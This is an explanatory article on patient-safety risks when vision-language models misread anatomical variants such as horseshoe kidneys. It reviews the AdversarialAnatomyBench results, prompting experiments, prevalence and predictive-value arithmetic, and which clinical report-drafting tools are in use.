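# Patient-safety risks when multimodal AI misreads rare anatomy, and how to gather evidence for deployment

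## Anatomical variants and the software that reads medical images

Some people have a single fused kidney, a second ureter on one side, an extra vertebra, or a heart and liver on the opposite sides from usual. AI models now draft radiology reports, and a model trained mostly on typical bodies can describe typical anatomy in a patient who does not have it. For example, a patient with pain in the side might have an abdominal CT scan that shows a horseshoe kidney, and the draft report might describe two normal kidneys. In a horseshoe kidney, a bridge of tissue joins the two kidneys, nearly always at their lower ends, into one U-shaped organ lying across the spine.

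This patient is an illustration, but the error is easy to reproduce. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), a range of AI models misidentified images of fused kidneys as showing two separate kidneys 96% of the time.

A urologist planning to remove a kidney stone needs to know if a bridge of tissue joins the patient's two kidneys, forming a horseshoe kidney. StatPearls (2024), a clinical reference work, reports that the blood supply varies between horseshoe kidneys. In one study, 90 of them had 387 arteries, more than four each on average, and tying off any artery cuts off blood to the part of the kidney it supplies. A segment of colon may also lie behind the kidney, where stone surgery could injure it. About a third of people with a horseshoe kidney have no symptoms from it and often learn of it by chance from a scan for something else, so the software's draft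 report may be the first record of it.

The wrong draft will not necessarily injure the patient. The radiologist may notice the bridge and correct the sentence, the urologist may look at the scan, or the patient may never need an operation. A wrong answer on a test image, a wrong sentence in a real report and an injury therefore each need separate evidence.

### Variants, anomalies and how often they occur

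Mahgoub, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Anatomical Variation*, define a normal variant as a recognised configuration that differs from the most common one without being a disease, such as a lower molar with three roots instead of two. They largely exclude congenital anomalies, such as horseshoe kidney and extra fingers, from their review. An anomaly arises when an organ or limb develops abnormally before birth, and it can cause medical problems of its own. Horseshoe kidneys, for example, drain poorly and tend to form stones. The distinction matters to a doctor deciding on follow-up, but much less for software, which has to report an unusual arrangement in either case. "Anatomical variant" therefore covers both here, and "atypical anatomy" means the less usual arrangement when a test compares it with the typical one.

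The best-known variants are individually rare. Polydactyly, the presence of extra fingers or toes, occurs in 0.37 to 1.2 of every 1,000 live births (roughly 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 800), according to *A review of polydactyly and its inheritance* (Bubshait, 2022). The rate varies widely by place. *Epidemiology of congenital polydactyly and syndactyly in Hunan Province, China* lists 0.32 per 1,000 for southern Thailand and 2.34 for New York State.

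The usual figure for horseshoe kidney is about 1 in 500 people. *Determining the incidence of horseshoe kidney from radiographic data* found 23 cases in 15,320 imaging studies at a single institution, or 1 in 666. *Reviewing the complexities of horseshoe kidney* reports rates from 0.15% to 0.48% in dissections. Situs inversus, the mirror-image reversal of the organs in the chest and abdomen, affects about 1 person in 10,000. *Prevalence and cardiovascular phenotypes of dextrocardia and situs inversus among 277,396 adults* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 confirmed cases, or 1.4 per 10,000, among people who came for health check-ups in Beijing.

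At these rates, a hospital that scans 20,000 abdomens a year would expect to see about 40 patients with horseshoe kidney and two with situs inversus. The real numbers depend on which patients the hospital sees. StatPearls reports horseshoe kidney in 1 in 304 urology clinic patients and in 14% to 20% of people with Turner syndrome, a chromosomal disorder.

Other variants are common. A transitional vertebra, which sits at the border of two spinal regions and has features of both, is far more common than a fused kidney, and radiologists see it in routine practice. In one dental dataset that Mahgoub and colleagues review, 887 of 2,040 teeth (43.5%) had a C-shaped root canal. That proportion does not indicate the rate in any population, but a program that reads dental images could hardly treat the shape as unusual.

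### Missed duplicates, misplaced organs and wrong counts

A missed duplicate occurs when the report mentions only one of a patient's two copies of a structure. The standard example is a duplicated ureter, where two tubes instead of one carry urine from the same kidney. A misplaced organ occurs when the report describes an organ in its usual position but the patient's is elsewhere, such as "apex of the heart on the left" for someone with situs inversus.

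A wrong count means that the software reports the wrong number of structures in a set. Miscounting vertebrae is riskier than miscounting fingers, because doctors name a vertebra by counting, and one error shifts the name of every vertebra beyond it by one place. The draft about the horseshoe kidney also contains a wrong count, because the software added an organ.

The categories overlap somewhat, since missing a second ureter also means miscounting the ureters. In practice, they differ in the mistake that a reader of the imaging report is likely to make next. The reader may overlook a structure, look in the wrong place, or treat the wrong vertebra because it has the right name.

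### From image to sentence

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Most such models have an image encoder, a projection layer and a language decoder. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates every vector in the light of the others, so that the numbers for a patch of kidney also carry something about the tissue around it. The projection layer converts these vectors into the format in which the decoder represents words. The decoder receives the converted vectors together with the user's question and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary,

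P(next token | image vectors, question, answer so far)

and picks a likely one. That token joins the answer so far, and the calculation runs again.

Nothing in this procedure has to count kidneys. "Two" comes out if "two" is a probable continuation, and its probability depends on the image and also on what the model learned from its training data, in which nearly everyone has two. This learned expectation is the anatomical prior. Bayes' rule gives an idea of its weight, even though the model performs no such calculation explicitly. Before anyone looks at the scan, the odds of a horseshoe kidney are 1 to 499. After a look they are

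posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be with joined kidneys than with separate ones. A perfect reasoner would think a horseshoe kidney the likelier explanation only when the image favours it by more than 499 to 1. A clear view of the bridge does that easily, since separate kidneys almost never look that way. Having a prior is therefore no fault, and radiologists have one too. The trouble starts when the model extracts too little from the image, so that overwhelming evidence arrives weak, or when its expectation is stronger than the true frequencies justify.

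A model's error on joined kidneys can arise at several points. The encoder may give nearly the same vectors to joined and separate kidneys, because the bridge between joined kidneys fills only a few image patches. The projection layer may lose detail, particularly in designs that compress many patches into fewer vectors. The decoder may fall back on phrases that are common in reports. The prompt can also contribute, since "describe both kidneys" assumes that there are two separate ones. Mayer and colleagues name all of these as possible origins of the errors they saw. They suspect that the visual and language sides both contribute, but say that their experiments do not locate the fault.

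A model can also miss a variant because the image it receives doesn't show it. Most of the models that Mayer and colleagues studied accept only flat images, so the researchers represented a CT scan by a single slice. The bridge of a horseshoe kidney usually lies at the bottom, so a slice through the upper half shows two separate kidneys, and neither a person nor a model could identify the variant from that slice alone. Mayer and colleagues chose slices on which the answer was visible. A hospital that feeds single slices to a model would need to check that the variant is visible on them before attributing an error to the model's expectations.

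A purpose-built system has a narrower task and often no language decoder. One classifier in the review by Mahgoub and colleagues labels an X-ray as either transitional vertebra or normal. Its developers trained it on examples of the variant and can measure how often it is right, and the wording of a question cannot affect its output. But it cannot report anything outside its two labels, such as a horseshoe kidney.

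Software built for a narrow task can also be biased toward typical anatomy. A program trained to label vertebrae only on spines with the usual number will tend to find that number in other spines. Mahgoub and colleagues caution that accurately tracing the nerve canal of the lower jaw does not establish that a program can recognise a canal that splits in two.

### Scoring a tool on a rare finding

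Clinical decision support is software whose output informs a clinician's decision about a patient, such as a tool that drafts a report for a radiologist to edit and sign. To score such a tool, researchers need a reference standard, the method they accept as showing the true anatomy. The reference standard for the transitional-vertebra classifier was whole-spine CT or MRI.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a variant whom the tool flags. The classifier's sensitivity was 85.1%, or about 166 of the 195 patients in its test set who had a transitional vertebra. Specificity is the share of patients without the variant whom the tool does not flag. It was 61.9%, or about 73 of 118. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the variant. Based on the same counts, it was 166 of 211, or 79%.

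That 79% holds only for this test set, which was an enriched sample: 62% of its patients had the variant, many more than a clinic would see. For any other prevalence the value follows from

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

and it falls steeply as the variant gets rarer. The table applies the formula to a tool with the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and to an imaginary tool that scores 99% on both.

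| Patients who have the variant | PPV at 85.1% sensitivity, 61.9% specificity | PPV at 99% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 62.3% (the test set) | 78.7% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 91.7% |
| 1 in 500 (horseshoe kidney) | 0.4% | 16.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 (situs inversus) | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Horseshoe kidney occurs in about 1 in 500 patients, so five out of six alarms from even the imaginary tool would be false. A high accuracy can hide missed cases. A model that reports "two kidneys" for every patient would be 99.8% accurate, but its sensitivity for horseshoe kidney would be zero.

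### Where hospitals use these models

Mayer and colleagues write that vision-language models are increasingly part of clinical work, but they cite nothing for it. There is firmer evidence from 2026 on draft reports, and the largest figure comes from the United States. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a press release of November 2026, the company's models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October, including about 6.3 million X-rays and 1.7 million CT scans, and were adding more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists at Mosaic's parent company, Radiology Partners, review, edit and sign the drafts. This use on patients is well beyond the scale of an ordinary pilot, but it is still legally research, because the models are investigational and the radiologists work under a protocol meant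 to support authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies also reports that the models raised detection by about 40% on average across 50 conditions. These are the company's own figures. Expert panels reviewed a sample of cases in which the AI draft or the original report had flagged a finding, so they would never have seen a horseshoe kidney that both had missed. The company's examples of these conditions are fractures, lung nodules, pancreatic masses, malpositioned devices and similar findings. If only a tenth of those 1.7 million CT scans showed the kidneys, about 340 of the patients would have had a horseshoe kidney, but the company gives no figures on how the drafts described them.

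Elsewhere, the evidence is of regulatory approval or planned use. In South Korea, Deepnoid has device approval for M4CXR, a generative model that writes a preliminary report on a chest X-ray in 2.3 seconds. Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”* (July 2026) reports that the company plans to bring the model into hospitals through a partnership with a supplier of image-archive systems. Approval does not guarantee clinical use. The Korea Times' *Korea's medical AI advances, but clinical adoption remains slow* (2026) reports that Korean regulators had approved 549 AI medical devices by the middle of 2026, and that national health insurance covered 49 of them.

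Two other companies have announced an even weaker status, the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sale. Aidoc (2026) received it in June for First Read, which drafts text for chest X-ray reports, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced it in November for another drafting tool. Aidoc's announcement mentions nearly 2,000 hospitals, but that number covers its whole platform. The FDA (2026) was still collecting views on how to regulate generative devices when it issued a discussion paper in August.

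Triage software, which moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list, is further along. Aidoc has FDA clearance for a triage tool for abdominal CT and says that First Read shares the tool's underlying architecture. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports clearance for a program that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays. The program's developers derived it from a foundation model, a large general model that can be adapted to particular tasks. However, not all foundation models are vision-language models, and clearance to detect and locate findings doesn't cover writing reports. These products show that general models are entering radiology, but they are weak evidence that hospitals use vision-language models for triage.

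General chatbots are the hardest use to assess. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models that Mayer and colleagues tested, accept pictures of any kind, and a doctor or patient can upload a scan without involving the hospital or a regulator. The model that answers has no clearance for reading scans. The exchange may also go unrecorded in the patient's file, so it is difficult to see how anyone could produce a count like Mosaic's.

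## The same question on usual and unusual anatomy: AdversarialAnatomyBench

The 96% figure for fused kidneys comes from AdversarialAnatomyBench, a set of 200 medical images that Mayer and colleagues assembled at the German Cancer Research Center. Half show atypical anatomy and half show typical anatomy. The researchers asked 25 vision-language models the same questions about both halves, such as how many fingers a hand has, and compared the scores. "Adversarial" here means only that people find the images easy and models find them hard. The term often describes images altered to fool a model, but these show the unaltered anatomy of real patients.

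### How the test works

The images cover 20 body regions and seven kinds of imaging: X-ray, CT, MRI, magnetic resonance angiography (an MRI technique for blood vessels), ultrasound, fluoroscopy (live X-ray) and ordinary photographs. Each of the 34 questions has both atypical and typical images. For instance, one X-ray of the urinary tract shows a duplicated ureter, and its counterpart shows the usual two ureters.

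Every question has a short, exact answer, either a number or a category, so scoring needs little judgement. Twenty-three of the questions ask for a count. Each model received an image, a question and a neutral instruction to answer based on the image. The researchers removed any marks that could reveal the answer. A medical student helped them choose the CT and MRI slices.

The exact-answer format can hide what a model detected. A radiologist might describe a horseshoe kidney as two kidneys joined at their lower ends. If a model answers only "two", nobody can tell whether it detected the join. Marking that answer wrong is reasonable in a test of default answers, but a hospital would learn more from the full sentence the model writes in a report.

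The pairing makes it hard to score well by guessing. Suppose a model ignores the images and always reports two kidneys. It will be right on every typical image and wrong on every horseshoe kidney. A model that always reports one kidney will do the reverse. A model that picks at random, reporting two kidneys 70% of the time and one kidney 30% of the time, will score about 70% on the typical images and 30% on the atypical ones. The right answer on an atypical image always differs from the right answer on its typical counterpart, so on average any model that ignores the images obeys

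accuracy on typical images + accuracy on atypical images ≤ 100%

A model that reads every image correctly reaches 200%.

### From 71% to 28%

On average, the 25 models answered correctly on 71% of the typical images and 28% of the atypical ones. These figures add up to 99%, about the same total as a model would get by always giving the typical answer regardless of the image (100% on typical images and 0% on atypical ones).

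A model that always gave the typical answer would have scored 100% on the typical images, but the average model got 29% of them wrong. Some of the errors therefore reflect a general weakness at reading medical images. The gap in accuracy between typical and atypical images is a better guide to how much atypical anatomy adds.

The table gives the results for three well-known models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

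| Model | Accuracy on typical images | Accuracy on atypical images | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% (74–86%) | 43.9% (38–50%) | 36.0 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% (76–86%) | 40.0% (34–46%) | 41.0 | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% (75–86%) | 26.0% (21–31%) | 55.1 | 68% |

The last two columns show the same drop in percentage points and as a share of the model's score on typical images. GPT-5 fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, a drop of 36 percentage points, or 45% of its score on typical images. Mayer and colleagues use relative drops in their summary, from 39% to 51% for the three best models. The 39% drop is Llama 4 Maverick's, from 67% to 41%. Its drop is smaller partly because it already got a third of the typical images wrong, so a small drop is not a good sign on its own.

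The confidence intervals come from a stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much a score might change with a different sample of similar images. For each question, the procedure draws as many images as that question has, putting each image back after drawing it. The question about which side the tip of the heart is on has four atypical images, so in four draws one image may come up twice and another not at all. After all 34 questions, this gives a new set of 100 atypical images, on which the researchers compute the model's accuracy. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is called "stratified" because it draws separately for each question, which keeps each question's share of the test constant. The scores in the table are averages over the 1,000 sets, so GPT-5 has 43.9% although it answered correctly on 44 of the 100 atypical images.

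The drop is unlikely to be a fluke of a single run, because it appeared in all five runs of each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Rewording the question, using larger models and allowing more reasoning did not eliminate it.

The paired images come from different patients and often from different scanners, so a difference in image quality could produce a gap. Mayer and colleagues found that standard measures of image quality were similar in the two halves. They also lowered the resolution and contrast of all the images and added noise, and the gap remained.

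Three medical students, in their third, fourth and sixth years, answered the same questions. They averaged 91.2% on typical images and 83.0% on atypical ones, a drop of 8.2 points. They had little experience of clinical radiology, so most of the questions do not need specialist training. But they got 17% of the atypical images wrong, which suggests that some are hard to read and that a fair target for a model may be somewhat below 100%. Three students are too few to show how people in general would do, and the researchers did not test radiologists, but GPT-5's 44% on atypical images is still far below the students' 83%.

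These figures come from the 2026 revision of the paper. The first version, from December 2025, covered 22 models and had slightly different averages.

### How many of the wrong answers are typical answers

A model might score poorly on atypical images because it cannot count small objects in a grey picture, or because it reports what most bodies look like. Accuracy alone does not separate these explanations, but the bias rate helps. It is the share of answers on atypical images that would be correct for typical anatomy.

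Mayer and colleagues took the measure from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), in which Vo, Dang and colleagues tested models on familiar things with one detail changed. They used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, making 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other patterns. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05% and their bias rate was 75.70%. For the animals' legs alone, accuracy was 2.12%.

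Suppose a model is shown ten images of six-fingered hands and answers "five" for seven of them, "six" for two and "seven" for one. Its accuracy is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and its bias rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The remaining 10% is a different kind of error. A model that was just bad at counting would answer "seven" about as often as "five", so the excess of "five" answers suggests that a bias toward the usual five fingers is influencing the count.

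On AdversarialAnatomyBench, GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of the atypical images. It gave the typical answer on 49.1% of them, which is its bias rate, so nearly nine in ten of its errors were the typical answer. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the error rate was 74.0% and the bias rate was 69.0%, so the proportion was more than nine in ten. Some questions have several typical answers. For example, adults normally have 28 to 32 teeth, so the benchmark counts any number in that range as typical.

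The bias rate is less informative for questions with only two possible answers. If a patient's heart points to the right, a model that gets the side wrong must answer "left", which is also the typical answer. A model that guessed at random would have a bias rate of 50% on this question, even with no bias toward typical anatomy. The measure is more informative for counts, because a wrong count can differ from the typical one. A hospital that uses it should therefore report counting questions separately from questions about sides.

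Mayer and colleagues also report how often the models gave the typical answer for particular variants:

| What the image shows | Typical answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fingers (polydactyly) | Five fingers | 74% |
| Fused kidneys | Two kidneys | 96% |
| A duplicated ureter | Two ureters | 84% |

The ureter errors are failures to detect a duplicate ureter. The figure for fingers may be lower because they are easier to see. Six fingers lie side by side with gaps between them, while the bridge between two kidneys is a thin band of tissue among other organs. The researchers did not test this explanation.

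A high bias rate also does not show where in the model the error arises. To investigate this, Mayer and colleagues examined the image encoders of two open models, Qwen3-VL 8B and MedMO-8B-Next. They averaged each image's patch vectors into one vector and measured the distances between images. For nine of the ten most frequent questions, the closest typical and atypical images were nearer to each other than two typical images usually were. This suggests that the encoders do not sharply separate typical from atypical anatomy.

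However, this evidence is weak because the closest of many pairs will usually be close, even if the two groups differ overall. Averaging can also obscure a detail that fills only a few patches, as the researchers point out.

For everyday pictures, the evidence suggests that the error arises after the image encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it identified the number of an animal's legs with 95.26% accuracy. The encoders had captured the extra leg, and the models lost or overrode this information afterwards. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a horseshoe kidney on a CT slice. Developers need to know which stage fails, because an encoder that misses the bridge of tissue joining the kidneys needs better training, and rewording the question can't recover the missing information. If the encoder captures the bridge but the decoder doesn't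 use it, developers have to change how the model uses the encoder's output.

### A few images per variant

The 100 atypical images are spread unevenly over the 34 questions. Sixteen belong to a question about whether the lungs are ventilated and 14 to a question about fingers or toes. Only four other questions have more than three atypical images. They concern teeth, contact between the liver and spleen, the tip of the heart, and the bronchi (the main airways of the lungs).

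The figures for kidneys and ureters therefore rest on at most three images each. The percentages look more precise than they are because 25 models answered, many of them closely related, such as the five sizes of Qwen3-VL. The 96% is good evidence that many models make the same mistake on the same few images, but not of how often any one model would make it across a hundred patients with horseshoe kidneys.

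GPT-5's scores on single variants need the same caution. It scored 0% on 16 of the 34, but many of these scores reflect a single answer, which is too little to establish a blind spot. Nineteen questions have at least two atypical images each and account for 85 of the 100, so the other 15 must have one each. On one image, a model can score only 0% or 100%.

If GPT-5 had the same 44% chance of being right on every atypical image, we would still expect about 12 scores of 0% by chance, given how the images are spread over the questions. The actual number, 16, is slightly higher, which is weak evidence that GPT-5 is less accurate on some variants than others. It does not show which ones, so a hospital could not use the list to decide that GPT-5 is safe for one variant and unsafe for another.

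The uneven spread also affects the overall result. When Mayer and colleagues weighted variants equally rather than images, GPT-5's gap grew from 36.0 to 46.3 percentage points. The first figure gives the most weight to lungs and fingers because the researchers found more images of them, while the second counts a variant with one image as much as a variant with 16. Neither figure is the correct one, and a hospital would want weights that reflect its own patients and how much harm each error could do.

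The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty that comes from having so few images. If a question has only one image, the bootstrap draws that image every time, so the question adds nothing to the width of the interval. The same happens when a model gets every image for a question wrong, because every new draw is also wrong. Treating GPT-5's 100 atypical answers as one simple random sample would give an interval of about 34% to 54%, which is wider than the reported 38% to 50%. Neither interval accounts for variants that the test leaves out.

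The main result still holds. Even the wider interval for GPT-5 stays well below its 79.9% on typical images, and the drop appears in models from several companies. Most of the uncertainty is about how large the drop is for a particular variant, which a hospital would need to know before using a model on, say, patients with kidney stones.

### From teaching images to patients

Many of the images come from Radiopaedia, an online collection of radiology teaching cases. Others come from public research collections of chest, limb and dental X-rays, and two doctors gave permission to use their images of horseshoe kidneys. People who submit teaching cases tend to choose clear examples. In routine scans, an anatomical variant may be harder to see, or the radiologist may be looking for something else. A model could therefore do worse in routine practice than on this test.

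Using single images could have the opposite effect. A radiologist scrolls through a whole CT scan and can follow the lower end of each kidney to see whether they meet. Some software also processes whole scans, and it might find a bridge that is hard to see on one slice. Mayer and colleagues also left out earlier scans, which could show that a patient was already known to have a horseshoe kidney. The test therefore doesn't measure the error rate of a tool that has this information.

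All of the images were publicly available, so some may have been in the models' training data. The researchers argue that such leakage would inflate the scores, so performance on unseen images would be no better than reported. That is reasonable for the scores, but the effect on the gap between typical and atypical anatomy is harder to predict. The true gap would be wider than the 36 points reported for GPT-5 if the models had learned the atypical cases from pages that name the variant, and narrower if they had mostly learned the typical ones.

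"Atypical" in this test also covers more than "anatomical variant" usually does in medicine. The images include a triplet pregnancy and an unventilated lung, which can result from disease or surgery. These cases help show whether a model gives a default answer. But the 28% average over all 100 images combines them with fused kidneys and duplicated ureters, so it is not the accuracy for congenital variants alone.

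The test set is an enriched sample in which half of the images show atypical anatomy. This makes it easier to find this kind of error, which would barely affect a model's overall accuracy on ordinary patients.

Most of the 25 models are general-purpose. Four were trained for medicine (MedGemma 4B, Lingshu-7B, MedMO-4B and MedMO-8B Next), and all four are small. The benchmark did not test the report-drafting systems of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Deepnoid, Aidoc or Harrison.ai. Those companies may have trained their models on far more scans, including more scans of variants, so we cannot infer their performance from GPT-5's score. That score is still a good reason for a hospital to ask each company for results on atypical anatomy.

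The test also does not measure how clinicians act on the answers or whether patients are harmed. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly show that models perform worse on clinically relevant tasks when patients have atypical anatomy. Their small experiment with clinical decisions gave more complicated results than the counting questions did.

### What newer models might score

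The models in the test date from 2025, except for the two MedMO models, which their developers described in a 2026 paper. There appear to be no published results on AdversarialAnatomyBench for the leading models released in 2026. The closest evidence, from tests with non-medical pictures, suggests real progress but a substantial remaining gap.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design. It contains 554 pairs of pictures, each made by generating a picture of something familiar and then editing it to change the number of some part, so that a rabbit might have four ears. The pictures are artificial, but because the two in a pair are nearly identical except for the edit, they allow a tighter comparison than scans of two different patients. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8, with reasoning switched off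 in the main test.

Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures, which accounts for 77% of their errors. Again, a high score on typical cases was a poor guide to performance on unusual ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the usual pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones.

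People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These scores are based on the majority answer from 25 people per picture, which removes most individual slips, so they are not directly comparable with the average of three medical students. But they show that the edited pictures were easy to read.

The models' two average accuracies add up to 141%, well above both the 100% limit for models that ignore the image and the 99% on AdversarialAnatomyBench. The difference from AdversarialAnatomyBench could have several causes, including newer models, clearer pictures and the four answer choices that Alzahrani and colleagues offered, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of it is due to progress.

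The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures from which the researchers had removed a part, but for only 22% to 36% of the pictures to which they had added one. If scans follow the same pattern, a model would be more likely to overlook a missing kidney than an extra one. The medical results are compatible with this, since the models gave the typical answer more often for fused kidneys (one organ fewer) than for extra fingers or ureters, but there were so few kidney images that the difference could easily be chance. A hospital that tests a model should include cases with missing structures as well as extra ones.

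In 2025, o4-mini did best of the five models that Vo and colleagues tested, with 20.25% accuracy on the altered pictures. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, has since listed much higher scores on the same test for later models: 80.6 for its own Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.8 for GPT-5.4. ByteDance Seed reported these figures itself and does not explain in the table which of the test's questions they cover. The test had also been public for some time, so developers could have trained on it or on similar pictures. Still, the rise is large enough that the 2025 results are a poor guide to how well current models handle altered logos and animals.

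Current models may not do as well on unusual anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16% on the altered pictures and 40% on the atypical medical images, so a score on one test does not translate into a score on the other. Developers can produce any number of pictures of five-legged dogs, but scans of duplicated ureters are scarce. The 28% average is for models from 2025, and the figure for current models is unknown. A hospital can test a model it is considering, because Mayer and colleagues have published the images, questions and code. The correct answers are also public and may have been in the model's training data, so a high score would be more convincing if the model also did well on scans from the hospital's own archive.

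## What changed when models were warned or asked for a clinical decision

A hospital that finds a model misreading rare anatomy could switch to a larger model, warn the model that the anatomy may be unusual, or give it more time to reason. Mayer and colleagues tested all three approaches on AdversarialAnatomyBench. Some models improved, but none of the approaches closed the performance gap between typical and atypical images.

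### Larger models, warnings and longer reasoning

The researchers tested the effect of model size by comparing five versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, ranging from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On typical images, accuracy was 71.0% for the smallest model and 78.0% for the largest. On atypical images, it was 25.0% and 25.9%. The three models in between scored from 22.0% to 27.1% on atypical images, with no consistent trend by size.

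The commercial families showed a different pattern. GPT-5 answered correctly on 43.9% of the atypical images, GPT-5 Mini on 31.9% and GPT-5 Nano on 27.1%, even though Mini did as well as GPT-5 on typical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.0%) also did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash (25.0%). These models may differ in training as well as size, so their results don't contradict the Qwen result. They do suggest that a hospital can benefit from comparing models, as long as it tests them on atypical cases.

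Mayer and colleagues warned eight models that the image "might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy". Seven gained 4 to 14 percentage points on atypical images, and GLM-4.5V lost 6. A 14-point gain would lift GPT-5 only from 44% to 58%. A separate prompt telling the models to ignore "population biases" did not help.

The researchers also tried nine other wordings on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They asked the models to think step by step, to describe the image before answering, or to consider only what was visible. In one prompt, they asked the models to reason in German, in case the bias came from English training text. The gap remained with every wording.

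More reasoning made little difference either. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, at three levels of reasoning effort. As Gemini's limit rose from 1,024 to 24,576 tokens, its accuracy on atypical images went from 42.9% to 40.0% and then to 44.0%. No model's accuracy on these images varied by more than about 4 points between levels, although GPT-5 gained about 6 points on typical ones. Mayer and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot recover information that the model never extracted from the image. That is a plausible explanation, but a strong enough expectation of typical anatomy could produce the same result.

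Finally, they showed three models two solved examples before each question, one with typical anatomy and one with atypical. A model asked to count fingers, for example, would already have been shown a hand that didn't have five. This didn't close the gap either.

### "Unsure" answers, alarms and boxes

A model that often misreads unusual anatomy would still be useful if it signalled when to call a radiologist. Mayer and colleagues therefore allowed the models to answer "Unsure". On average, the models gave that answer for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never answered "Unsure", although they were wrong on about 60% of the atypical images in the main test.

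When the researchers asked whether anything atypical was visible, most models made the opposite error and answered "yes" for most images, including the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images, but its explanation described the relevant variant in only 34.1% of them. Some of the flags on typical images may have been justified, because an image with normal kidneys can show a problem elsewhere. Still, a radiologist could not use a model that flags most scans to decide which ones need a second look.

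The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure in question. Gemini drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the atypical ones. Qwen3-VL did so for 57.5% and 18.0%.

Mayer and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors arise before the model words its answer. The evidence for that is weak, because these models write each box as four coordinates, one token at a time. A decoder biased toward five fingers could write five boxes just as it writes "five". The answer implied by the boxes also matched the model's ordinary reply only 62% of the time for Gemini and 46% for Qwen3-VL, so the boxes are a poor guide to how the model reached that reply.

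### Suggesting an atypical answer

In one experiment, Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave them the answer that would follow, and asked for a different answer only if the image gave direct visual evidence for one. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images but wrong for typical ones, where the researchers drew it at random from the correct answers for atypical images of the same kind. For example, the models might be told that an ordinary hand had six fingers.

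| Model | Atypical images, usual prompt | Atypical images, with suggestion | Typical images, usual prompt | Typical images, with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 95% when the prompt contained the correct answer, so that score does not show that it had become good at recognising variants. Its score on typical images is more informative. A false suggestion cut that score from 80% to 42%, although the images were the same and the prompt asked the model to follow visual evidence.

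The images still had some influence. The sum of GPT-5's two scores rose from 124% under the usual prompt to 137% with the suggestion, while Gemini's rose from 121% to 125% and Llama's fell from 108% to 107%. All of these totals are above 100%, the limit for a model that ignores the images. The suggestion therefore mostly moved errors from atypical images to typical ones, and only GPT-5 became noticeably better at telling the two apart.

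A hospital cannot use this as a remedy, because it would need to know the answer before asking. Suppose it suggested a horseshoe kidney to GPT-5 for 10,000 patients, 20 of whom had one. If GPT-5's average rates applied, the model would be right about 19 of the 20, instead of 9 without the suggestion. But it would also be wrong about roughly 5,800 of the other 9,980 patients, instead of 2,000.

### Choosing between two courses of action

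Clinicians usually count kidneys to inform a decision, so Mayer and colleagues wrote two-choice questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images. One question, about a first-trimester ultrasound, is whether the patient needs only the routine second-trimester scan or a referral for genetic counselling and possible amniocentesis (sampling the fluid around the fetus with a needle). The right choice depends on whether the fetus has a visible nasal bone. Another is whether one neonatal resuscitation team is enough for a premature delivery, which depends on how many fetuses the scan shows.

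Questions that ask for a clinical decision are hard to write. The researchers dropped one about whether a person with a single kidney could donate it, because the answer depends on much more than the image.

In this test, the cautious option was right only for atypical anatomy. The table compares three models with a rule that always picks the cautious option. Judging by the percentages, the test used 35 images of each kind, so the last column is the average of the other two.

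| | Atypical images | Typical images | All 70 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 22.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 42.9% | 61.4% |
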